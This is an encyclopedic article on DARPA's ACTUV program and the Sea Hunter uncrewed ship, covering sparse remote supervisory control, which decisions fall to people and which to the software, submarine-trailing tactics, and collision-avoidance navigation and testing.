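# Sparse remote supervisory control in DARPA's ACTUV program and on Sea Hunter

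## What DARPA meant by sparse remote supervisory control

Under sparse remote supervisory control, a distant person sets an uncrewed ship's objectives and keeps watch, while software aboard chooses the course, speed and tactics. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, used the phrase from 2010 for its Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) program. The program ran until January 2018 and produced one ship, Sea Hunter, a 130-foot trimaran meant to follow submarines for months with nobody aboard. The US Navy has since operated Sea Hunter and a sister ship, Seahawk. Most of what outsiders know about the concept comes from DARPA and the prime contractor, Leidos, which both had reason to describe it favorably.

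### The submarine problem

A diesel-electric submarine runs on batteries when submerged, which makes it very quiet. Lewis Page, a journalist who had spent 11 years in the Royal Navy, wrote in The Register's *US plans crewless automated ghost-frigates* (2010) that various minor powers owned such boats in small numbers and that some people in the major navies took them very seriously. Fortune (2016) named China and Russia as countries bringing quieter ones into service. DARPA justified a separate sonar project in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) by saying that passive sonar, which only listens, was becoming less useful for searching large areas.

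Finding a quiet submarine is hard. Following one is much easier, but a navy has to commit a warship and its crew to each submarine for as long as the submarine stays out. Scott Littlefield, the program manager at DARPA by the time the ship was finished, said on a press call on 6 April 2016 that the Navy had a finite number of crewed ships, did not expect to get a lot bigger, and could not be everywhere at once. DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable* (2016) is the transcript of that call.

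DARPA proposed to have a machine follow submarines openly. As The Register described the plan, an ACTUV would pick up a submarine as it left port, or whenever its position was otherwise known, and stay close behind it using active sonar, which sends out loud pulses and times the echoes. The submarine's crew would hear every pulse, which was acceptable because the aim was a "continuous overt trail". This also saved the cost of making the ship quiet. The ship only had to be faster than its target. Nuclear submarines can sometimes outrun a surface ship, but diesel-electric submarines cannot, because one submerged sprint at top speed leaves their batteries almost flat.

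Staying close to a hostile submarine is dangerous if a war starts, because the submarine may fire first. The Register quoted DARPA's response that a cheap ship with no crew brought a "disruptive change in ASW operational risk calculus" (ASW is anti-submarine warfare). In other words, the Navy could accept losing one. Littlefield was a little more guarded in 2016, telling reporters that ACTUV was not exactly expendable, but that losing some of the vessels in an all-out war would be acceptable if it reduced the threat to crewed ships.

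All of this depended on the ship being cheap. DARPA aimed for about $20 million per ship in series production. On the press call, Littlefield said the first ship cost $22 million to $23 million to build, excluding design and software, and cited a cost model that put operations at $15,000 to $20,000 a day. At those rates, the notional 70-day mission used by the designers would cost roughly $1.05 million to $1.4 million. In announcing the christening, DARPA (2016) claimed that the ship's costs were a fraction of those of the crewed vessels then doing similar work. That may well have been true, but when a Reuters reporter asked Littlefield for the difference in cost, he gave only ACTUV's figures, so the size of the saving is unclear.

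Sea Hunter was a small ship. Littlefield gave its full-load displacement as 135 to 140 tons, including about 40 tons of fuel. He expected a top speed of 26 or 27 knots from its two diesel engines, though nobody had yet tested the ship in open water. Ball (2016), writing for a trade site, gave a length of 132 feet and a slightly higher displacement of about 145 tons. Breaking Defense noted that the Navy's smallest crewed warship, the Cyclone-class patrol boat, was 179 feet long and displaced 380 tons. Despite its size, Sea Hunter carried enough fuel, by Littlefield's account, to reach anywhere in the world from US territory without a mother ship.

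### The 2010 wording and its parts

The phrase entered DARPA's budget request in February 2010, mistyped as "spares remote supervisory control". DARPA had already spent $2.4 million in fiscal 2009 on the program, then called Extremely Long Endurance Surface Vessel, to produce concept designs and work out how the Navy might use such a ship.

A fuller description appeared that October, when DARPA began awarding design contracts. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned surface vessel able to track quiet enemy submarines* (2010), a shore-based supervisor would give the ship "high level mission objectives" and monitor its "autonomous performance" through an intermittent beyond-line-of-sight link.

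A *shore-based supervisor* is one person, or one post, responsible for the ship from land. DARPA never strictly required the supervisor to be on land. *Unmanned U.S. frigates to stalk submarines*, a news report from February 2010, described the operators as "on shore or on a ship". In 2016 Littlefield still treated the location as open. The supervisor would work from a shore station for the first tests, and later from wherever suited the mission.

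The supervisor gives the ship a high-level mission objective, such as searching a stretch of ocean, and leaves the route and maneuvers to the software.

*Monitoring autonomous performance* means that the supervisor watches how well the software is doing the job. This differs from standing watch on a bridge, where an officer looks at the sea and decides what to do about it.

Once the ship is over the horizon, line-of-sight radio no longer reaches it and messages normally go by satellite. This beyond-line-of-sight link was "intermittent", meaning that the designers could not count on it at any given moment. Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each close the distance between them by a nautical mile every two minutes, so a supervisor who might be out of contact for longer than that cannot be relied on to avoid a collision.

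The last part therefore determines most of what the ship must do for itself. Military & Aerospace Electronics listed these tasks as safe navigation under maritime law and the collision regulations (COLREGS), use of the sensors, and tactics suited to the target's behavior and the conditions at sea. DARPA added on its program page, *ACTUV*, that the ship would have to manage its own machinery reliably and cope with "an intelligent adversary", meaning a submarine captain trying to shake it off. Earlier uncrewed surface vessels had needed none of this, because crewed ships launched them, steered them by radio and picked them up.

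By December 2011, when DARPA asked industry to bid for the construction and testing of a prototype, it had settled on three objectives. They stand in DARPA's *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phases 2 through 4* (2011), the public notice of the solicitation:

1. Design, build and demonstrate an experimental vessel from a clean sheet, on the assumption that nobody steps aboard at any point in its operating cycle.
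2. Demonstrate that an independently deploying uncrewed naval vessel is technically viable under sparse remote supervisory control, and so open the way to a new class of maritime system.
3. Demonstrate a "game-changing" anti-submarine capability and move it quickly to the Navy.

DARPA made the control arrangement a separate objective here, to be proved independently of the submarine trail, so the result could count even if the Navy found some other use for the ship. Ten months earlier, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) had already listed operating autonomous ships "at theater or global ranges" under this model as the second goal, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) repeated the wording.

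### Supervisory control and its neighbors

DARPA took the term "supervisory control" from older engineering literature. Thomas Sheridan, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea from the 1960s onward, partly with remote manipulators in mind. A person on Earth steering a machine on the Moon must wait more than two seconds to see the effect of each movement, so it is easier to send a short instruction and let the machine carry it out. Under the strict definition in Sheridan's 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, one or more people program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer itself closes the control loop. This means that the computer repeatedly measures what is happening, compares it with what should be happening and acts on the difference, with no person in the cycle.

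Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles: planning the task, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome. On ACTUV, planning would mean choosing a patch of ocean, and teaching would mean sending the order to search it. The supervisor monitors and intervenes at check-ins, reviewing the ship's state and changing its orders if necessary.

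In remote piloting, a pilot ashore watches a camera or radar picture and commands the rudder and engines directly. The link has to stay up, with little delay, for as long as the vessel is under way, because nobody is steering if it drops. Each vessel also needs its own pilot. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a wider move from manual control of single vehicles toward one operator commanding several semi-autonomous ones and handling a flow of tasks.

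The other extreme is a ship that nobody monitors. It leaves port with its instructions loaded and needs no communications link. But nobody can call it back if a crisis ends or the submarine turns out to be friendly, and nobody learns of a failed pump until the ship does not return. Being unable to call it off would be a serious defect in a naval vessel that pings a foreign submarine in peacetime.

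ACTUV was meant to fall between the two, though DARPA kept remote piloting as an option. DARPA's *Wanted* (2015), a request to industry for better sensors, described sparse supervision as the way the ship was designed to work and added that a person could pilot it from a distance "should the mission or specific circumstances require it". DARPA said the same at the christening a year later.

### How sparse was "sparse"?

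In 2010 the supervisor's link was intermittent. In April 2016 Breaking Defense reported that DARPA envisioned "constant human supervision" for ACTUV, though without the constant remote control that a Predator drone needs. This seems to conflict with the 2010 arrangement, since nobody can supervise constantly through an intermittent link.

DARPA had used much the same language itself, so the wording was probably not just a reporter's loose paraphrase. Its christening announcement of 7 April 2016 described the ship in the main text as designed for sparse remote supervisory control, and in the picture caption as "still remaining under human supervision at all times". Whoever wrote the announcement evidently saw no conflict between the two descriptions.

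Littlefield's definition, from the press call the day before, largely explains why. He told reporters that under "sparse supervisory control" there is "still a human being in control", but that this person "is not joy-sticking the vessel around". Sydney Freedberg of Breaking Defense then asked which decisions the ship could make alone, and Littlefield gave an example. A person orders ACTUV to go to a particular place in the ocean and loiter there. The ship plans its own waypoints and avoids other vessels on the way. Once there, it needs a person to give the next order, which might be to go somewhere else and search for a submarine. If it detects one, it begins trailing it without further instruction. Any change of mission requires a human command.

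In that example, two orders cover a transit, a wait, a search and a pursuit. "Sparse" describes how often a person gives commands, while "constant" describes whether a person is there to watch. Littlefield said that a human being at the end of the satellite link "is monitoring and controlling what ACTUV does", and he mentioned no gaps in the monitoring. Sheridan's definition already included both intermittent programming and a continual flow of information. Read this way, most of the contradiction disappears, and nothing about the commanding had changed since 2010.

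DARPA's expectations for monitoring the ship probably did change. Under the 2010 statement, the supervisor would both monitor the ship and send it orders over an intermittent link. By 2016 DARPA planned to use the link for tasks that are poorly suited to an intermittent connection. If another ship called ACTUV on the bridge-to-bridge radio, the system would patch the call through by satellite to a person, and such a call needs an answer within moments. Littlefield also counted on the cameras and the satellite link to identify anyone who tried to board the ship or steal it. Neither arrangement proves that the link was continuous, and in 2016 he was talking about a ship on its way to tests off California, with an operator aboard for safety. Still, the designers had evidently come to expect a link that was up most of the time.

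The phrase "at all times" is consistent with an intermittent link if it means that a person is always on duty and responsible for the ship, and checks on it whenever the link allows. This is the most natural interpretation of the two accounts together, but it is not certain. DARPA did not quantify "sparse" in the 2011 notice, its budget requests or its 2016 press material. It specified neither an interval between check-ins nor how much of the time the link had to work. A ship that reported every ten minutes would fit the 2010 wording, and so would one that reported once a day, although the demands on the software and the person ashore would be very different.

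### Timeline of the program

- **2010.** DARPA announced ACTUV and invited companies to an industry day in Arlington, Virginia, on 16 February. In October it gave QinetiQ North America a $2 million contract for the first of four phases. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) won one of the same value, for six months' work, and Shephard Media's *SAIC to develop autonomous unmanned surface vessel concept for DARPA* counted six companies in the phase altogether.
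- **2012.** On 14 August DARPA chose SAIC to design, build and demonstrate the prototype. The contract was worth $58,485,318, according to DARPA's *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phase 2* (2012). SAIC later split into two companies, and the one named Leidos took over the work.
- **2014.** In September DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science agency, agreed to pay jointly for an extended test phase.
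- **2016.** The builders launched the ship in Portland, Oregon, on 27 January, and DARPA held the christening there on 7 April, giving it the name Sea Hunter. Littlefield expected to hand the program and the title to the ship over to the Office of Naval Research by the end of the year.
- **2018.** DARPA announced the completed transfer on 30 January, about a year after that target, in DARPA's *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018). The Office of Naval Research continued the work under the name Medium Displacement Unmanned Surface Vehicle, and its program officer, Robert Brizzolara, singled out autonomous control as the challenging area on which his office was already working.

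## Which decisions stayed with people and which went to the ship

DARPA never published a list of which decisions it gave to the ship and which it kept for people. Such a list would belong in the concept of operations, the document that explains how a military program intends to use a new system. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) listed that document as complete but included none of its contents.

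The best public evidence is Littlefield's press call of April 2016. Other sources are short announcements from the first-phase contractors and press accounts of a concept video that SAIC released in December 2012. The video deserves more caution because SAIC made it to promote its design, about three years before the ship was launched.

Littlefield said that the ship works within "defined bounds of decisions that it's allowed to make". The only general bound he gave was that a person must order any change of mission, so what the ship may decide on its own depends largely on what counts as a change.

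### From the pier to the search area

SAIC expected a person to steer the ship out of harbor at the start of a mission. Live Science's *Watch a Futuristic Robot Ship Track Enemy Submarines* described a human pilot who could operate the ship remotely until it was clear of the harbor. New Atlas, working from the same video, reported that the ship needed human control only when entering and leaving a busy port. Defense Update's *Autonomous ASW* instead described a sailor on board who would start the vessel and help guide it out. SAIC probably had remote piloting in mind, since DARPA's founding assumption was that nobody would step aboard during the operating cycle.

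At sea, the supervisor decides where the ship goes and what it does there by giving what Breaking Defense called "general orders", such as which area to sweep.

Software aboard the ship planned its route and handled collision avoidance. The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) at Carnegie Mellon University developed the path planner for Leidos. According to NREC, the planner used the mission objectives and nautical charts.

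In his example of a transit and a search, Littlefield assigned the waypoints and avoidance maneuvers to the ship but did not mention speed. A person probably could not have controlled speed over an intermittent link, because a ship dodging a freighter or chasing a submarine has to speed up or slow down at once. Speed also affects how long the ship can stay out. Littlefield told reporters that it would not last 70 days at top speed but could last longer than that if it spent more time loitering. A supervisor who wants the ship on station for two months therefore has reason to care how fast it travels on the way. DARPA's public descriptions do not mention any speed or fuel limit that the supervisor could set.

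### First contact and classification

The ship could search with its own sensors, but in SAIC's concept, sonobuoys would more likely detect the submarine first. Defense Update described aircraft, drones or ships dropping these floating sonar devices to cover a wide area. When one picked up a possible submarine, ACTUV, already waiting nearby, would sprint to the spot. Defense Update did not specify who would order the sprint. Under Littlefield's rule, a person should, since leaving the loitering point to hunt for a submarine changes the ship's mission.

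On arrival, the ship brings in its sensors one after another:

1. A medium-frequency sonar in the two side pods checks whether a submarine is there and marks out the "area of uncertainty", the patch of sea in which it could be.
2. Two higher-frequency sonars in the main hull make the track more precise.
3. Close to the target, magnetometers pick up changes in the magnetic field and add information about what the submarine is doing.
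4. Once the ship has a continuous track, a very high-frequency sonar builds up an acoustic image, which serves to identify the individual submarine.

Defense Update mentioned no person in any of these steps. Military & Aerospace Electronics had likewise reported in 2010 that DARPA planned for the ship to use its sensors autonomously. The claim that the ship would also identify the submarine has weaker support. It comes from New Atlas, which wrote, based on SAIC's material, that the ship would be able to determine the submarine's make and model.

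SAIC left room for the operator to correct the ship's mistakes, such as tracking a false target. According to New Atlas, the operator could "easily take over" in such cases. "Easily" seems optimistic, because the operator would need to see a fair amount of sonar data to notice the mistake, and an intermittent satellite link is a poor way to send it all.

### Holding a submarine that wants to get away

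Once the trail begins, the submarine's crew will try to shake the ship off. DARPA made the software responsible for countering these attempts, under the heading "autonomous interactions with an intelligent adversary". The first-phase contractors gave similar accounts of the job. According to Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman awarded unmanned surface vessel contract from DARPA*, the ship would "trail and monitor targets autonomously" and respond to their behavior. SAIC's announcement, carried by MarineLink, described a continuous autonomous track over the submarine's entire deployment.

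ACTUV's designers had little choice but to leave tracking decisions to the ship. A submarine that turns sharply or hides under a passing merchant ship may be gone within minutes, and a supervisor who learns of it at the next check-in would be too late to help.

People had a say in the tactics on land, years before the ship sailed. In April 2011, before anyone had written the autonomous software, DARPA released a free simulator that added ACTUV to the commercial naval computer game *Dangerous Waters*. DefenceTalk's *DARPA Anti-Submarine Warfare Game Goes Live* (2011) carried the agency's announcement. Players had to follow simulated submarines that used real evasion techniques, while steering safely through commercial traffic. They could submit their tactics, and DARPA promised to build the best ones into the prototype.

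Cacas's *Can a New Sub Chaser Learn From the 'Crowd'?* reports early results from Rob McHenry, who managed the program before Littlefield. McHenry said that the simulation had been downloaded more than 30,000 times and that more than 5,000 participants had uploaded their results. Several players had succeeded in parts of the simulation where members of his team had failed. He also admitted that some anti-submarine specialists were very skeptical of the exercise. In Sheridan's terms this is teaching, though unusually the teachers were anonymous members of the public.

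A second source of tactics was game theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the outcome also depends on an opponent's choice. DARPA sponsored the game theory work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). According to Shephard Media's *SIS wins DARPA contract for autonomous anti-submarine tracking*, another first-phase contractor, Spatial Integrated Systems, had already built its ship-control system around an artificial intelligence engine that JPL first developed for the Mars Exploration Rovers.

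JPL used a pursuit-evasion model, in which one side tries to catch the other, for reacquiring a lost submarine. For following one the ship is already trailing, it used a leader-follower model and solved it in two stages. The software first sets out both sides' options in a matrix and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own strategy alone. It then refines the ship's strategy using a Stackelberg equilibrium, which applies when the sides move in turn and the first side chooses knowing that the other will see its move and respond as well as possible.

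A small invented example shows how the first stage works. Suppose the submarine is about to turn left or right, and the ship must commit itself before it knows which. The figures are the ship's chances of keeping contact:

| | Submarine turns left | Submarine turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Ship goes left | 90% | 30% |
| Ship goes right | 50% | 90% |

If the ship always goes left, a clever submarine captain will always turn right, and the ship will keep contact only 30 percent of the time. If it always goes right, the captain will turn left, and the ship will keep contact 50 percent of the time. The ship does best by choosing at random, going left 40 percent of the time and right 60 percent. It then has a 66 percent chance of keeping contact whichever way the submarine turns (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 against a left turn, and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 90 against a right turn). If the real software mixed its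 moves like this, a supervisor could approve the method in advance but could not know which way the ship would turn.

JPL also expected the submarine to have help from hostile surface boats, and the ship had to obey the collision rules while holding the trail. Under COLREGS, a power-driven vessel generally gives way to another one crossing from its starboard side. A boat that kept approaching from starboard might therefore push ACTUV off the trail without breaking any rule that the software could recognize. Littlefield said that the ship would move away from anyone who came too close, which such a boat could also exploit. None of DARPA's public accounts explains whether holding the trail or avoiding the boat should take priority, or whether a person would decide.

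JPL planned to try its software on surrogate boats before moving it to ACTUV. The game and the JPL work are good evidence of what DARPA wanted the ship to decide, but they do not show that Sea Hunter could outwit a submarine captain.

### Reporting, breaking off and going home

When Freedberg asked, Littlefield confirmed that ACTUV could carry out a sweep by itself and then report that it had found something, so the ship sends the first report without being asked.

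It is less clear who receives the contact data. Defense Update described ACTUV as one node in a surveillance network shared with naval forces, P-8A patrol aircraft and Triton drones, which suggests that others might get the data directly. Littlefield mentioned only a person at the other end of the satellite link. He also suggested that a Littoral Combat Ship, a small crewed warship, could control ACTUV as a sort of mother ship. The supervisor would then be aboard with the people who most needed the data.

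According to later summaries of a December 2012 Wired report, the supervising sailor could end the trail and order the ship back on patrol if the contact turned out to be no threat. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with Littlefield's rule, because returning to patrol is a change of mission. A person also answers radio calls from other vessels.

Littlefield's 70-day mission ends with a return to port, but he did not say who starts the trip home. By his rule, a person should order it. But if the ship runs low on fuel while trailing a submarine and the link is down, it must either turn back without an order or keep going until it drifts. A competent designer would surely have programmed the ship to keep a fuel reserve, though DARPA did not describe one in public.

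### The division in a table

In the table below, "stated" means that DARPA or its program manager explicitly said who would make the decision, and "stated aim" means that DARPA said its goal was for the software to make it. "Implied" means that the allocation follows from Littlefield's rule or from how the ship had to work.

| Decision | Who makes it | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering in and out of a busy port | Person, remotely | New Atlas; Live Science | Contractor's video |
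| Search area and general orders | Person | DARPA press call; Breaking Defense | Stated |
| Waypoints and avoiding maneuvers | Ship | DARPA press call | Stated |
| Speed | Ship | DARPA press call | Implied |
| Machinery settings | Ship | DARPA program page | Stated aim |
| Use of sensors | Ship | Military & Aerospace Electronics | Stated aim |
| Sprint to a reported contact | Person | DARPA press call | Implied |
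| Classification of the contact | Ship, with human correction | Defense Update; New Atlas | Contractor's concept and video |
| Start of a trail after detection | Ship, under the search order | DARPA press call | Stated |
| Approval to trail a particular submarine | Unknown | None | Public record silent |
| Tactics during the trail | Ship | DARPA program page; Shephard Media | Stated aim |
| Choice between holding the trail and giving way to a hostile boat | Unknown | None | Public record silent |
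| First report of a find | Ship | DARPA press call | Stated |
| Return to patrol after a harmless contact | Person | Wired, through later summaries; DARPA press call | Second-hand, and implied |
| Conversation with other mariners | Person | DARPA press call | Stated |
| Return to port | Person | DARPA press call | Implied |
| Breaking off when the link is down | Unknown | None | Public record silent |

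### Who authorizes a trail?

Following another country's submarine for weeks with active sonar is a political act. The submarine's government may regard it as harassment or as preparation for an attack. War on the Rocks considered other uncrewed boats of the time useful for low-level tactical problems, but said ACTUV might have strategic consequences "right up to the nuclear level". Submarines are attractive carriers for nuclear weapons because they are hard to find, and a cheap ship that could follow one without losing it would threaten that advantage.

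Baker (2025), writing for the Center for Global Security Research, raised a related worry about uncrewed vessels. She hypothesizes that they fit badly with maritime law when states use them in the gray zone, meaning hostile competition short of war, and that this friction may make a confrontation worse in unpredictable ways. Her hypothesis concerns a much wider class of craft than ACTUV, but it is relevant to a ship designed to be a nuisance to foreign submarines in peacetime.

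ACTUV was unarmed, and *DARPA Director Praises Navy's Aggressive Use of Autonomous Sea Hunter* (Kreisher, 2019) reported that DARPA's director, Steven Walker, wanted humans to make the "lethal decision." That principle does not settle who may start a trail. According to Defense Update, shadowing was meant to keep the submarine open to attack if it moved against friendly forces, so ACTUV would be tracking the target for whoever fired the weapon.

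No public account of the program states that only a person could start a particular trail. In Littlefield's example, the last human action is the order to search, and he mentioned no pause for approval between detection and trailing. The order to search therefore also permits the ship to trail whatever it finds.

How much this matters depends on how the search begins. If the ship picked up a submarine leaving port, people would normally know whose it was, and sending ACTUV to wait outside the harbor would amount to choosing the target. The problem is more serious in a sweep of open ocean. In SAIC's sequence the acoustic image comes last, after the ship has a continuous track, so the trail would begin before anyone had identified the submarine. It might belong to an ally, since several American allies operate diesel-electric boats, and its crew would have been hearing the sonar for some time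 before a person could consider the political consequences.

If DARPA had required human approval before the ship began trailing a submarine, the ship might have lost the submarine while waiting for an answer over an intermittent link, and the program's purpose was to keep trailing it. A human veto avoids that delay because the ship starts trailing and the supervisor calls it off if necessary. However, the supervisor can do this only while the link is working, so an unwanted trail would presumably continue during a gap in communications.

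SAIC hoped the ship would follow a submarine for its whole deployment. Relations between the United States and the submarine's country could change a great deal in that time, so a trail that a person wanted at the outset might no longer be wanted. The supervisor could end the trail, but no publicly described rule required anyone to confirm, after a week or a month, that it should continue.

The Navy may well have decided which officer could order a trail without publishing that decision. Littlefield was explaining what the software could do, while the chain of command determines who may give such an order. A fleet commander could insist on approving every search, or keep the search areas away from certain coasts, without any change to the software.

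## How the ship steered and looked after itself between check-ins

No matter who approved a search, the software had to carry it out with nobody at the helm. Antanitus (2016), in *Maritime Autonomy*, saw most of the program's risk in this software rather than in building the ship.

### From radar echo to rudder

Leidos built on JPL's Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing (CARACaS) and on software from DARPA's Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars in mock city traffic. The Urban Challenge software became the basis of the NREC path planner. Antanitus dates CARACaS to the 1990s and the Mars rover project, but NASA Tech Briefs described it as a recent product in October 2008, so Leidos probably inherited something newer than he suggests. JPL's *Autonomy and Perception for Uncrewed Sea Surface Vehicles* notes that rovers and uncrewed ships both depend on their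 own sensors and decisions, with only sparse input from distant operators.

Leidos' patent *System and method for fusion of sensor data to support autonomous maritime vessels*, filed in December 2015, is the most detailed public account of the ACTUV software. It describes a design, and some parts of that design may not have been used at sea.

The software first has to turn radar echoes into a list of vessels. Each echo may come from a vessel it is already tracking, a new vessel, or something else, such as a buoy or a wave. A tracked vessel that returns no echo may be hidden behind something, or it may have gone. If two fishing boats pass close together, each echo could belong to either boat, so the software keeps several explanations, ranks them by likelihood and uses later radar sweeps to choose between them. Engineers call this multi-hypothesis tracking. The number of explanations grows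 with every sweep, so the software has to keep discarding the unlikely ones.

The ship also has to predict where each vessel is going. Leidos compared several prediction methods on simulated tracks, without real radar data, running each method 200 times. A simple filter that assumed constant velocity did badly when the target accelerated. Particle filters, which track many possible positions and speeds at once, did best when the target mixed straight runs with turns.

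The tracks feed a shared picture of the surroundings, which the patent calls the World Map. Several decision engines use it at the same time. One might be keeping the ship near a submarine while another responds to an approaching freighter, and these tasks can require different courses. Arbitration logic then selects one action.

Neither Antanitus nor the patent explains in detail how Sea Hunter's arbitration worked. In CARACaS, all the active behaviors contribute to the result. JPL used multi-objective decision theory to find an action that was "good enough" for all the goals together. Plain averaging would be dangerous, because the average of a left turn and a right turn around a buoy is a course straight into it. On Leidos's test boat in 2017, a software component instead handed control from one planner to another according to priority.

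The path planner uses sensor data and the ship's position and motion, as well as the charts and mission objectives, according to NREC's *Path Planning for Autonomous Vessel*. It also allows for the ship's top speed, acceleration and ability to turn. These limits matter more than they do for a car because a ship responds slowly and the planner has to consider a much larger area. The supervisor can give the planner waypoints that are far apart, or a box in which to loiter. NREC adds that the planner follows operating rules that can change at "the discretion of the local captain", although the ship has no captain.

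JPL developed separate planning software for trailing a submarine. According to NASA Tech Briefs' *Target Trailing With Safe Navigation for Maritime Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2013), a strategic planner used maps of where the ship could detect the target to produce a queue of waypoints, some with arrival times and headings. A local planner then steered to each waypoint while avoiding hazards. If the ship lost the submarine, the software could follow a search route supplied by another system. JPL had implemented only a "key subset" of COLREGS at that stage. No public document makes clear how much of this planning software Leidos kept alongside NREC's.

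On the test boat, the software sent its course and speed commands to an ordinary autopilot, which operated the rudder and engines.

### What the collision rules demand

COLREGS assign duties according to how two vessels approach each other. The give-way vessel must keep clear, by early and substantial action. The stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed, so that the other can predict where it will be. For two motor vessels in sight of one another, the main cases are these:

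| Encounter | Duty |
|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | Both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side |
| Crossing | The vessel with the other on its starboard side gives way and avoids passing ahead of it |
| Overtaking | The overtaking vessel gives way |

A motor vessel must also keep clear of sailing vessels, boats that are fishing, and vessels that cannot maneuver freely, unless one of them is overtaking it.

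The stand-on duty is awkward to program because the rules don't define its limits by distance. A stand-on vessel may act once the other is clearly failing to give way, and must act when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. NREC observed that COLREGS are less well defined than traffic laws, and that an autonomous ship has to behave like a crewed one to avoid confusing others. Bob Touchton, Leidos's chief autonomy scientist, likewise wanted the ship to avoid maneuvers that would "surprise or alarm" nearby crews, even ones that prevented a collision (*Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea*, 2016).

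### A crossing encounter, step by step

In this invented example, Sea Hunter is heading north at 15 knots. A freighter six nautical miles to the northeast is heading west at the same speed.

1. **Tracking.** After several radar sweeps the software has a steady track. The freighter stays 45 degrees off the starboard bow while the distance shrinks, which means that the ships are on a collision course. They are closing at about 21 knots (15 × √2) and will collide in 17 minutes.
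2. **Choosing the rule.** The freighter is crossing from starboard, so Sea Hunter must give way. Littlefield described this decision on DARPA's press call as "primarily a geometry kind of question".
3. **Comparing courses.** The planner projects possible courses and speeds forward to see which would end in a collision. The JPL patent by Aghazarian, Howard and colleagues (2014), in *Target trailing with safe navigation with colregs for maritime autonomous surface vehicles*, uses a technique of this kind, called velocity obstacles. The display in JPL's *USSV* marks collision headings in red, headings that COLREGS forbid in purple, and good ones in green. Here, straight ahead is red. A turn to port might avoid the collision but would take Sea Hunter across the freighter's bow, so it is purple. A sufficient turn to starboard, passing behind the freighter, is green.
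4. **Turning.** Suppose Sea Hunter turns 30 degrees to starboard when the freighter is three nautical miles away. As the speeds are equal, the closest distance is the range multiplied by the sine of half the turn. That gives 3 × sin 15°, or 0.78 nautical miles (about 1.4 kilometers), if we ignore the time the ship takes to turn.
5. **Resuming the route.** The ships are closest about seven minutes later. Once the freighter is clear, the planner sets a new course for the waypoint.

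The supervisor has nothing to do here, and the encounter could begin and end between two check-ins.

A late turn would be much less effective. *The Evolution of an Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vessel*, by Donaldson and Bernier, gives the distances Leidos set for its test boat during seabed surveys in 2017, which it ran at about 7.5 knots. A vessel within 1,000 meters triggered a COLREGS maneuver, and one on course to come within 500 meters triggered an avoidance maneuver. At the speeds in the example, the two ships would close a 1,000-meter gap in about a minute and a half, and Sea Hunter would have to turn 60 degrees instantly just to stay 500 meters away. Sea Hunter's settings were presumably larger, but Leidos did not publish them.

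### Why radar was not enough

In April 2016, Littlefield listed Sea Hunter's sensors for detecting other ships. The vessel had two navigation radars on different frequency bands and a smaller third radar, so that it could cope if a sensor failed. It also had a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which larger vessels broadcast their position and type. Littlefield put the threshold for carrying AIS at 300 tons, which leaves out most yachts and many fishing boats.

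In March 2015 DARPA called radar a "90 percent solution" for detecting other ships. It cited no test, so this was probably a figure of speech rather than a measured detection rate. Radar's more serious weakness was classification, because an echo does not show whether a vessel is under sail or power.

Misidentifying a vessel can reverse which one must give way. Suppose a yacht under sail approaches from Sea Hunter's port side. If the software classifies it as a motorboat, it applies the rule for two motor vessels, which makes Sea Hunter the stand-on vessel, and holds course. But a motor vessel must keep clear of a sailing vessel, so the yacht's skipper also holds course, expecting Sea Hunter to turn, and the two remain on course for a collision.

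COLREGS also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". A human lookout watches for other vessels' lights at night and for their day shapes, the black balls, cones and diamonds that show, for example, that a ship is fishing or cannot maneuver freely. In fog, the lookout listens for whistles and bells. Fog also changes the steering rules, because the stand-on and give-way duties apply only when vessels can see each other. A ship that relies on radar therefore needs another way to judge visibility.

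The Navy had already recognized the problem for a smaller craft. Navy SBIR's *Optical Perception System for Situational Awareness and Contact Detection* (2011) invited small companies to develop an optical lookout for an uncrewed minesweeping boat. DARPA's 2015 request for information covered similar ground for ACTUV. DARPA asked for short proposals in three areas:

- cameras, laser rangefinders and other sensors that could image ships at 4 to 15 kilometers, by day or night and in haze, fog and rain
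- software to detect, track and classify ships in those images
- software to recognize day shapes and navigation lights

A year later the work was unfinished. Littlefield said that radar was still the main detection tool, and that the cameras would classify vessels once the software was ready. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research were also working on a pair of cameras that could measure distance. Engineers had shown on another test platform that software could recognize sound signals, but they had not yet installed it on Sea Hunter.

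When a reporter from Maritime Executive raised the lookout rule, Littlefield replied that a qualified operator would stay aboard for the near-term tests. He cited safety and "completeness" in addressing all the COLREGS. So when Sea Hunter was christened, it could not keep a full legal lookout without a person.

### What Leidos tested before the launch

While the shipyard built Sea Hunter, Leidos tested the software in a laboratory and then on a surrogate vessel, the workboat Pathfinder. Former naval officers helped write more than 750 scenarios of meeting, crossing and overtaking, with the ship as either the give-way or the stand-on vessel. Antanitus reports more than 26,000 simulation runs, or roughly 35 per scenario. The U.S. Naval Institute reported about 22,000 laboratory scenarios, which may be an earlier count of the runs.

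The designers chose the scenarios by the Taguchi method, which tests a small, balanced selection from a large set of combinations. Five factors, such as speed or angle of approach, with four settings each produce 1,024 combinations, which a standard Taguchi array samples in 16 runs. This is efficient for finding the effect of each factor, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when several unusual conditions coincide, as they often do in collisions.

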